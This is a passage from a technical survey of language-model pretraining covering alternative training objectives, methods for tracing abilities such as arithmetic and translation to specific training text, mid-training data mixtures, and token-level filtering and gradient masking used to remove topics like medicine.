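Next-token loss depends only on the probabilities that the network produces, and many different internal states can produce the same ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, found that in ordinary training the final activations for different tokens became more alike and made use of fewer dimensions. Their method adds a second target. As well as predicting the next token, the model has to predict how one of its own early layers will represent that token. Because this representation depends on context, the "bank" of a river and a "bank" that lends money give different targets. The combined loss is:

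L = L_next-token + λ (1 − cos(P(hₜ), zₜ₊₁))

Here hₜ is the final activation at position t, P is a small added network, and zₜ₊₁ is the early-layer representation of the next token. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors it compares point in the same direction. The weight of the second target, λ, worked best at around 1. Training treats z as fixed, so it cannot lower the loss by changing the target.

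Zhang and colleagues trained matched pairs of models from scratch. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, the average score over 13 benchmarks rose by 0.8 points at 1.9 billion parameters, 2.1 at 3 billion and 2.7 at 9 billion. Conventional models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters gained 1.0 to 1.8 points on a smaller set of tests. Training the largest model took about 2% more compute.

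That model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 15.3% to 21.0%. Its GSM8K score rose from 30.1% to 32.5%. The GSM8K gain could be due to chance, since the test has only about 1,000 problems, but the smaller mixture-of-experts models also improved slightly. The gains seem to depend on predicting the next token's representation. When the target was the current token's representation instead, the model did worse than with ordinary training, and pushing activations apart without any prediction didn't help either.

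### Diversity against precision

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, changed the next-token loss itself. They show that cross-entropy is equivalent to a system of rewards. Suppose the model draws a token at random from its own probabilities. A correct token, which has probability p, earns 1/p, and a wrong one earns nothing. Their version changes the reward for a correct token to:

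(1/p)^((1 − p)^β)

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. For the 7 in the sentence about apples, with p = 0.25, the reward is then 4. Lowering β to −0.25 raises the reward to about 4.4, so training concentrates probability more strongly on the correct token. Raising β to 0.5 reduces the reward to about 3.3, which leaves more probability for alternatives.

Wu and colleagues pretrained models of 1 to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, then put the models with 4, 10 and 20 billion parameters through mid-training and reinforcement learning on mathematics. The precise setting beat ordinary cross-entropy at all three sizes, by about 0.9, 1.8 and 1.3 points on average. The diverse setting tied with the precise one at 4 billion parameters, barely beat cross-entropy at 10 billion, and was 2.4 points below it at 20 billion. The results therefore favor precision over diversity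 only in the two larger models, although diversity might seem the better preparation at any size because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model produces.

The grade-school problems in GSM8K were too easy to show a difference between the three values of β. Before reinforcement learning, the 20-billion-parameter model answered about 96% of them correctly at least once in 64 attempts under each value.

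### Rewards instead of prediction

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in an ICML position paper that general intelligence requires reward-based pretraining. Most text contains the results of reasoning without the reasoning. A model trained on "5 + 3 = 8" can lower its loss by learning that "=" follows the second number, without learning to add. Han and colleagues think that such habits can prevent later reinforcement learning from finding better methods. They propose using rewards from the start, first on artificial tasks that involve few tokens, and keeping factual knowledge in a separate memory.

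Some of the evidence comes from a test in which six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, wrote simple programs in two obscure programming languages. The prompts explained the rules, but average accuracy was only 12% in one language and 29% in the other, so skill in familiar languages evidently transferred poorly. The test can't show that next-token prediction was the cause, because it didn't include a comparable model trained on rewards from scratch. The models tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

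In Go on a 9 × 9 board, a program trained only on rewards won every game against one trained to imitate leading players. It won 66% of games against a program trained first by imitation and then on rewards, with a penalty for straying from what it had imitated, and 92% when the penalty was stricter. Han and colleagues accept that training on rewards alone and starting with imitation could produce equally strong programs with no penalty and unlimited training. They say that language models generally need the penalty because without it they drift into gibberish that still earns rewards. But Wu and colleagues trained models on mathematics by reinforcement learning without the penalty, and the models' scores rose.

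Training a language model from scratch on rewards is still very hard, so Han and colleagues used a substitute experiment for language. They gave Qwen 1.5B, an open-weight model, multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. It scored 89% on test questions before reinforcement learning and 93% after. When the researchers fine-tuned it on answers alone before reinforcement learning, it scored 80% afterward and no longer wrote out steps. This is a good argument against training on answers alone, but weak evidence against next-token pretraining, which had already produced the 89% score.

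The practical objection is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a network with random weights and a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10⁴⁶ chance of writing a particular ten-token solution. Smaller artificial tasks would make the search feasible, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting skills might not transfer to ordinary language. They also concede that generating the data for reinforcement learning is expensive, and that knowledge and reasoning may be hard to separate. For example, choosing a porcelain cup for very hot coffee could involve either.

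### Matching the objective to the target

For GSM8K, next-token prediction is a sound default if the training text includes worked solutions. Theorists have proved, under certain assumptions, that it improves coverage, meaning it makes good answers likely enough for sampling to find them. Multi-token prediction is worth considering when the first token of an answer depends on the last, for example when a model must solve a puzzle without writing out the steps. The clearest evidence for this comes from very small models, however. Masked prediction is better suited to filling gaps or classifying text than to answering a pupil's questions.

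A developer who wants broad improvement could add the NITP target, which adds little overhead. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning could try a slightly more precise loss. Training from scratch on rewards is practical for tasks such as board games, which have few possible moves and results that a program can score.

In models with billions of parameters, NITP and the reshaped loss mostly raised average scores by one to three points. Mid-training raised the smaller Olmo 3 model's mathematics average by 36 points without changing the objective. The comparison is rough, because the models and tests differ and mid-training also added text, but it suggests that a developer who wants a specific capability should usually try changing the training text before changing the objective.

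## Tracing an ability to the text that taught it

A developer who wants to change the training text first needs to know which text matters. A model might have learned to solve Beth's cookie problem from other word problems, from multiplication tables or from computer code. Researchers can count how often relevant text occurs, estimate how much each document affected an answer, or train the model again without the text. Counting takes the least computation but gives the weakest evidence. Retraining gives the strongest evidence, but it takes so much computation that researchers usually do it only with small models.

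### Counting relevant text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted the whole numbers in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of English text. They then tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, with questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" For each first number, they averaged the accuracy over second numbers from 1 to 50, and compared common numbers with rarer ones:

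gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, and the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Someone who knows how to multiply does about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. Scarcity alone doesn't explain this, since even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times.

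These are correlations, and common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. The gap between common and rare numbers almost disappeared when GPT-J converted decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. A high count also doesn't show that a model is copying. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that translation scores rose with the number of relevant phrase pairs in the training text, but larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never occurred there. Frequent examples may have taught those models a skill they could apply to new phrases.

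Later work on models with open training data suggests that a model can rely on frequency for part of its training and then stop. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but the training text of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, mentions France about three times as often. The researchers checked which of three things best predicted a model's answer at each point in training: how often the text had mentioned each country, which country came first in the question, or which country is actually larger.

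Early in training, frequency was usually the best predictor of the models' answers. After 9 billion tokens, it best explained the answers of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model in 15 of 18 tests, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. The models then tended to favor a position in the question. On country area, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never got past this stage. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare the areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so after about 400 billion tokens.

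To test whether the text caused these stages, Chan and colleagues trained models of 163 million parameters on altered text. When they evened out how often the text mentioned each country, the frequency stage became much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. This also changed the topics of the text, so frequency may not be the only cause. With ordinary text, the early habit faded but did not disappear, and late in training the small models were still more accurate when the correct country was the more common one.

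Counting also requires access to the training text, which many developers keep secret. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) explores using a model's internal representations to predict how often terms occurred in its training text, without access to that text.

### Estimating the influence of a document

Counting requires a guess about which text is relevant. Influence functions need no such guess, because they estimate how an answer would change if any given document had counted slightly more in training:

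influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L(x, θ) is the loss on document x. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss on the document changes with the weights. The Hessian H measures the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the document can move the weights. The gradient ∇f converts that movement into a change in the answer's log-probability.

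Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradient of the document's loss is −2, the curvature is 4, and the gradient of the answer's log-probability is 3. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Because this is positive, giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely. A real model has billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate the curvature matrix H.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare factual recall with mathematical reasoning. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. Scoring the whole training set for a single question would have taken about as much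 compute as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found the results of individual steps in sampled documents outside the top 500.

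The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed a method instead. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. Text showing how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. Each document also influenced the mathematical answers less than the factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained. These results suggest that the models had learned a procedure from many examples.

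The formatting of the steps explained some of the overlap between questions. But control questions that looked similar and needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the same pattern, so wording alone is an unlikely explanation. A more serious problem is that the sample was a small part of the training text, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it and only appeared to use general methods. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but they describe their results as evidence rather than proof. They also ignored the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models generated the answers.

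To check the method, they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the smaller model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. They did not do this for pretraining. The pretraining data is also private, and no one seems to have replicated the work on a model with open data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) gives some indirect support, since pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular algorithmic skills. But such sequences are very different from web pages that explain how to find a slope.

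The results for GPT-J and the Cohere models are compatible. Ruis and colleagues chose tasks that their models got right at least 80% of the time and let the models write out their steps. GPT-J had to give each product directly and usually got it wrong. Its frequency gap was much smaller for addition, which it did well. A model may therefore depend on familiar numbers until it has a reliable procedure.

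Documents can also be too large a unit. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite earlier evidence that influence varies greatly between tokens in the same document. In their own experiments, they removed medical ability by filtering out individual tokens. A high influence score also doesn't mean that a developer should add more of the same text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the most influential past examples are not necessarily the best ones to show a model next, and that these methods are specially suited to explaining why some text works.

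### Where translation came from

Researchers have traced translation further than most abilities, by both measuring the relevant training text and removing it. Radford and colleagues filtered non-English pages out of GPT-2's training data, but a language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, or 0.025%. Earlier work on translation without paired texts had typically used about 500 times as much French.

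Some of this French came with its translation. One English page had "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" followed by "I'm not a fool" in brackets, and another included the remark that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum". Understanding the French helps a model predict the English in such passages. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU from French into English but only 5 in the other direction, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. Radford and colleagues credited the better score to the model's strong command of English. They did not retrain GPT-2 without the French fragments, so their count of those fragments shows only a possible source of the ability.

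Briakou, Cherry and Foster (*Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, 2023) looked for translations in the training data of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. They first used a language tagger to find passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. They then represented the meaning of each sentence as a vector and paired sentences from different languages if their vectors were close together. Only 1.4% of passages were bilingual and 0.34% contained a translated sentence, but the training data was so large that this came to more than 30 million translation pairs. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only whole sentences paired with English.

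The pairs were also of good quality. A conventional French-to-English translation system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset. Briakou and colleagues used the pairs to find better prompts. Translations in the training text often followed a label in their own language, such as "Français:" rather than "French:". When the researchers used such labels in their prompts, PaLM wrote in the requested language far more often.

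Retraining PaLM would have been too expensive, so Briakou and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on a similar mixture of languages. They then replaced the examples containing translations with other bilingual text. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) went further and removed all the bilingual documents they could detect from open web text.

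| Study | Parameters | Text removed | Worked examples in prompt | BLEU with the text | BLEU without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briakou and colleagues | 1 billion | Translations, 0.5% of training examples | 0 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| Briakou and colleagues | 1 billion | Translations, 0.5% of training examples | 5 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| Briakou and colleagues | 8 billion | Translations, 0.5% of training examples | 0 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
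| Briakou and colleagues | 8 billion | Translations, 0.5% of training examples | 5 | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| Shao and colleagues | 1.35 billion | All bilingual documents, about 2% of the text | 5 | 22.3 | 9.8 |

Briakou and colleagues measured translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian. Shao and colleagues averaged scores over both directions between English and French, German or Spanish, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Both studies still found that a very small share of the training text accounted for much of a small model's ability to translate.

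Shao and colleagues also put different parts of the bilingual text back. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, such as thesis abstracts, dictionaries and property listings, raised the score to 20.2, though these were only about 14% of the bilingual documents. Restoring documents that mixed languages without translating, which were five times as common, raised it only to 12.4. Scores on reasoning tests in the same languages changed little in any version. The translations therefore seem to have taught the models to translate, while the models learned enough to reason in each language without them.

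Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, showed that it also matters whether sentences appear next to their translations. They trained two models with 1.1 billion parameters on the same text, including millions of sentence pairs. One model saw each sentence next to its translation, while the other saw it next to a random English sentence. Without examples in the prompt, the first scored 22.0 BLEU from English into Indonesian and the second scored 2.0. From Indonesian into English, the scores were 27.5 and 14.7. The pretraining objective helps explain the difference, because a sentence only helps a model predict its translation if both are in the same stretch of text. The researchers trained each model once, so chance could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

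Removing the text gives strong evidence that it mattered to the model tested, but weaker evidence about larger models, which may learn the same ability in other ways. In Briakou and colleagues' experiments, removing translations lowered the larger model's score by only two or three points. After they removed all the non-English text they could detect, that model still scored 17.3 BLEU translating from the four languages into English when given no examples. It could do this only for languages written in the Latin alphabet, which suggests that it used shared words or foreign text that the detector had missed.

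Removing every example is also very hard. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on nine languages with no translations added on purpose, but some still got in. No experiment has yet shown how well a model the size of PaLM would translate without such text.

A developer could run the same kind of test on word problems by removing worked solutions from Olmo 3's open training text, replacing them with other mathematics and retraining a small model. If the model's GSM8K score fell, the solutions would have contributed something that the other mathematics did not. If the score stayed the same, the model might have learned the procedure from other text, or the developer might have failed to find and remove all the solutions.

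### Traces of the objective

Some features of an ability come from learning to predict text in general, so removing particular documents would not get rid of them. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) studied one such effect using shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same rule decodes every message, whether or not it is a common phrase, but language models are more accurate when the answer is probable text.

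We would expect this from an imperfect decoder trained to predict text. Suppose that, from the coded letters alone, the decoder's odds are 4 to 1 for the correct word over a wrong one, but the wrong word is 10 times as likely in that position in ordinary text. Combining the two gives odds of 10 to 4 in favor of the wrong word. A perfect decoder would be certain of the letters, so the word's frequency would make no difference.

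Training a model to reason may reduce such errors, but it did not remove the effect in OpenAI's o1. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), o1 decoded 92% of shift ciphers correctly when the answers were most probable and 47% when they were least probable. It also did worse on improbable answers when reversing lists of words, swapping words and decoding Pig Latin, and it tended to use more tokens on them. The effect may be much smaller in the reasoning models of 2026, since models have improved greatly since o1, but there does not seem to be a comparable test of them.

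The same effect could produce errors in word problems. If Beth shared her 96 cookies among 15 people, each would get 6.4, but a model might answer 6 because textbook problems about sharing usually have whole-number answers. A developer could test for this by changing the numbers to create two sets of problems with equally difficult steps, one with typical answers and one with unusual answers, and comparing the model's accuracy on them.

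## Adding and removing training text

A developer who knows or can guess which text teaches an ability can steer what a model learns from next-token prediction by changing the amount of that text, without changing the loss function. If one token in 10,000 depends on subtraction, as in the sentence about apples, learning to subtract lowers the average loss by only 0.0002 bits per token. If one token in 100 does, the reduction is 0.02 bits, so the training signal for subtraction is roughly a hundred times stronger. Removing such tokens weakens the signal in the same way.

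### Composing a mid-training mixture

Olmo 3 is a well-documented example of adding text. Ettinger and colleagues drew its 100 billion mid-training tokens from a pool of about 2.2 trillion. Web pages and academic papers made up about a third, to keep the mix from differing too much from the pretraining text. Code made up 20%, mathematics 19%, questions with answers 14%, written-out reasoning 8%, and instructions with responses 6%. Language models generated or rewrote all the mathematics in that 19%. One dataset contained 100 variations on each of 7,500 practice problems, with solutions written as Python programs or discussed in conversation.

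The developers used small test runs to choose between sources. They usually mixed 5 billion tokens of a candidate source with 5 billion tokens of web pages, trained an unfinished model on the mixture, and compared it with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web pages alone. For mathematics, they tried 25 sources in 80 runs and kept five. A set of rewritten mathematical web pages raised the GSM8K score by 27.4 points, and an older set of synthetic problems raised it by 38.2. These figures overstate the effect of the sources, because they compare the model with itself before the run and so include any benefit from the web pages. The developers of the older set had also used GSM8K to measure its success.

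Sources that help separately can compete for space in a mixture. To see how much, Ettinger and colleagues ran the full 100 billion tokens with two lopsided mixtures and compared their scores with those of the final one:

| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning text | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
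| No question-and-answer or instruction text | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 | 77.4 |

The final mixture scored 3.5 points lower in mathematics and 7 to 8 points higher on the two kinds of questions. Leaving out mathematics, code and reasoning lowered the mathematics score by 30 points and barely raised scores elsewhere.

In a test run, the model scored 0 on GSM8K when the instruction text included special markers for the start and end of each chat message, compared with 49 without them. The model had begun to produce the markers itself, so the scoring program could no longer find its answers. The developers also discovered that all of GSM8K had leaked into their mid-training pool. The score was slightly higher after they removed it, perhaps because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. Leaked problems therefore probably don't explain Olmo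 3's score of 80.6%, although removing leaks did lower the scores on some other tests.

Testing every pretraining mixture at full size would have been too expensive, so Ettinger and colleagues trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures. They fitted formulas that predicted each task's score from a mixture's proportions, then searched for the proportions with the best predicted scores. The resulting mixture gave more weight to pages about science and software. When they tested it on 1-billion-parameter models, the average score improved, but scores on 13 of 54 tasks fell slightly.

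Averages can hide such losses. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) gave seven base models about 27 billion tokens of mid-training each. With mathematics, code and science in the mixture, IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 rose from 56.3% to 74.2% on GSM8K, one of a standard set of six tests. Its average on the other five fell by 3.2 points, with drops of more than five points on three tests of common sense and truthfulness. Because the gain on GSM8K offset these losses, the six-test average stayed at about 66%, and *PRISM* describes the model's general performance as preserved. A developer who wants to know whether adding an ability has weakened others should therefore leave the target test out of the average.

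Because Olmo 3's mixture is public, other developers can vary it. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes three models trained on slightly different versions of it. Averaging their weights produced a model that did better than any of the three.

### Text that shows how to reason

Some additions prepare a model for later training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters with the same reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B stalled at about 30%.

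The difference seemed to come from how the models approached problems before reinforcement learning. Qwen more often checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target. Llama showed little of this behaviour, so the training had little to strengthen.

To test the explanation, Gandhi and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to search a collection of mathematical web pages for the four behaviours. Checking and backtracking were rare even in these pages. They built one training set from pages that showed the behaviours and a control set from pages that barely showed them, and had the larger model rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set had only 8.3 million tokens. After continued pretraining on the first set, Llama improved about as much under reinforcement learning as Qwen did, but it improved little after continued pretraining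 on the control set.

The control makes it unlikely that the format or the extra mathematics was responsible. Pages with a lot of checking and backtracking might also differ in other ways, such as by covering harder problems. But in another experiment, fine-tuning Llama on Countdown solutions with wrong answers prepared it as well as fine-tuning on correct solutions, as long as the wrong solutions showed the right behaviours. This suggests that the behaviours mattered more than correct answers, at least for one puzzle and small models.

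Olmo 3's developers applied this idea by generating reasoning text for tasks such as debugging a program or working back from an answer to the original problem. Compared with web pages alone, this text and a set of problems with automatically checked answers raised the GSM8K score from 18.4 to 26.8 in a small test run, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 55.2 to 53.7.

More varied training text may also help. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own solutions, which were written using general problem-solving strategies. As the number of strategies rose from 1 to 64, the model's average first-attempt accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 9.25% to 11.5%. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that mid-training should be judged partly by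 whether it supplies the component skills that reinforcement learning requires. Qu cites a controlled comparison in which using part of a fixed budget for mid-training improved the final result.

### Removing a topic token by token

Developers routinely remove spam and badly written pages to improve a model in general. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that this may matter less when compute is plentiful and text is scarce, since sufficiently large models tolerate low-quality text and can learn from very noisy text. That ability is a problem for developers who remove a topic to keep a model from learning it, because a large model may still learn from whatever the filter misses.

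Rathi and Radford tried to produce models that knew little medicine but kept their knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for withholding dangerous knowledge while keeping related useful knowledge. They began by labelling medical tokens. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features, to find about 600 medical features in a 9-billion-parameter model. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. This can label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical, rather than only "catheter".

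Labelling all the training text this way would have been too expensive, so they trained a much smaller classifier on a labelled sample. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security.

Rathi and Radford then compared two ways to stop the models learning from the tokens that the classifier flagged. Masking the loss leaves a medical token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. Hiding the token also replaces it with a placeholder. Masking keeps the passage readable, but the model can still learn something about a medical word through pre-caching if that helps it predict the ordinary words that follow.

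They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and measured the loss on medical articles, biology articles and articles on other subjects. To express the effect on medicine, they asked how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

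The slowdown from filtering is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. Hiding medical tokens gave a slowdown of roughly 7,000 for the largest models. Removing whole medical documents gave a slowdown of about 30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge ratio of compute. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore does not mean that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56 times that of an unfiltered model with the same compute, and a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 1.19 times as high.

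The figure of 7,000 is also uncertain and is best treated as an order of magnitude. When developers increase training text in proportion to model size, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. One 7,000th of the compute for a model with 1.8 billion parameters would then train a model with about 22 million, which is smaller than any model in the series.

Other tests support the result. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores on other subjects hardly changed. In a free-response answer, one model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and peer pressure.

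Token filtering did better than document filtering because medical text is scattered across documents. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter must either discard a lot of non-medical text or keep a lot of medical text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, and about half of the tokens in them were not medical. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could produce the same medical loss as document filtering with less damage to performance on biology.

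### Confining a topic to removable weights

Labelling errors are a serious problem for filtering. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing all text that looks even slightly medical, but then the model needs more compute to recover its other abilities from the remaining text.

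In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) left the unwanted text in the training data and controlled which weights could learn from it. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few weights in every layer for the unwanted topic. If that topic is biology, passages labelled as biology update only the reserved weights. For some of the other passages, the method switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining passages, which may include some unlabelled biology, train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

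Unlabelled biology text could still teach the rest of the network. But once the reserved weights handle biology, the model tends to use them for unlabelled biology passages too, so those passages mostly update the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues measured how well this works by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With an ordinary filter that missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

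They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using topic labels for whole articles. For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Gradient masking produced a higher loss on biology than either filter. On the neighbouring subjects, its loss was between those of the two filters, so it kept some knowledge of chemistry and medicine that the stricter filter removed. It needed about 5 to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

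These models are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, so the experiments don't show how well a large model would answer biology questions. A practical advantage is that a single training run yields two models, one with knowledge of the topic and one without it.

### Entanglement and the cost to nearby skills

Biology and chemistry share vocabulary, facts and ways of reasoning, and a network may use some of the same internal structure for both. Researchers had long suspected that this overlap, called entanglement, makes removing knowledge more damaging. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

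The researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, varying the share of training steps that used selective gradient masking from none to all. More masking generally made the internal representations of biology and other subjects more distinct, or less entangled. The researchers then left the reserved weights in place and applied three standard unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model. For the same increase in biology loss, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to knowledge of other subjects in the least entangled models as in the most entangled one. The third did only 1.3 times as much damage in the most entangled model as in the least entangled, and the difference could be noise.

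This is good evidence that entanglement contributes to the damage, because the text and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models. However, gradient masking could have changed something else about the models that also made unlearning easier. For chemistry, medicine and the environment, the pattern was similar under two methods but unclear under the third.

No study seems to compare token filtering directly with gradient masking, so the choice between methods depends partly on which labels are available. Document filtering is the simplest, but it can discard a lot of useful text. Shilov and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that found 98% of the documents on hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, and using it would have removed more than 8% of the training text. Token filtering discards less useful text and does less damage to the model's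 knowledge of nearby subjects, and running the classifier takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. However, it needs accurate labels and has to start early in training. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, starting 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. Gradient masking works best when the labels miss some passages, and it can use labels for whole articles, but it increases the compute needed for training.

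All of these methods are generally harder to reverse by retraining than unlearning is, although someone with the weights and enough text can still teach the model the ability again. Sparing related skills may make the methods easier to reverse. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that actively suppresses medical ability during pretraining. Applying it only to medical tokens harmed the model's biology ability less than applying it to whole documents, but made medical ability easier to restore.

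### Abilities that are hard to isolate

Medicine is a favourable case for filtering because it has a distinctive vocabulary and a large body of specialist knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A harmful ability can also rely on the same skills as a useful one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems. It also lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from text that a filter would rightly accept as harmless.

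Word problems are hard to remove for similar reasons. A filter could take out every worked solution about cookies, but the model could still learn to multiply from price lists and computer code, and to follow a story from novels. Ruis and colleagues' influence estimates suggest that many documents each contribute a little to a model's mathematical reasoning. Removing enough of them to prevent a model from solving Beth's problem would probably also damage much of its other arithmetic.

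The text that produces a capability may also be impossible to recognise. Rathi and Radford's classifier detects medical content, which is only a proxy for text that improves medical ability, since some influential passages may not mention medicine. Attribution methods could in principle find these passages, but no one has yet shown that this works for a whole pretraining corpus. A model trained on filtered text can still use information in its prompt.

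Adding text has the same difficulty when nobody knows which text to add. Gandhi and colleagues could search for text containing checking and backtracking because they had compared a model that improved with one that stalled. Without such a comparison, a developer can only propose candidates and try them in small test runs, as Ettinger and colleagues did for mathematics.

Removing text would not help a tutoring company that wants hints instead of answers. The model can't give a useful hint about the cookies unless it can work out that there are 96.

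## Forecasting when an ability will appear

Before paying for a large training run, a developer wants to know whether the finished model will solve word problems. Developers usually train a series of smaller models in the same way and extrapolate from them. This predicts the loss well. The Marin team trained an open series of models called Delphi. The largest has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOPs (arithmetic operations) to train. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a forecast registered in advance and made with 300 times less compute than the run itself came within 0.2% of that model's final loss. *Meta Models* (2026) has since roughly halved the team's average forecasting error on the seven largest runs.

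Test scores are harder to forecast. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports GSM8K scores of 0.5% to 2% for every Delphi model below 10²² FLOPs, and 25.9% for the largest. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have seen an almost flat line. The average loss would not have been enough to predict the largest model's score either, because learning a skill like subtraction barely changes that average.

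### The claim that abilities emerge

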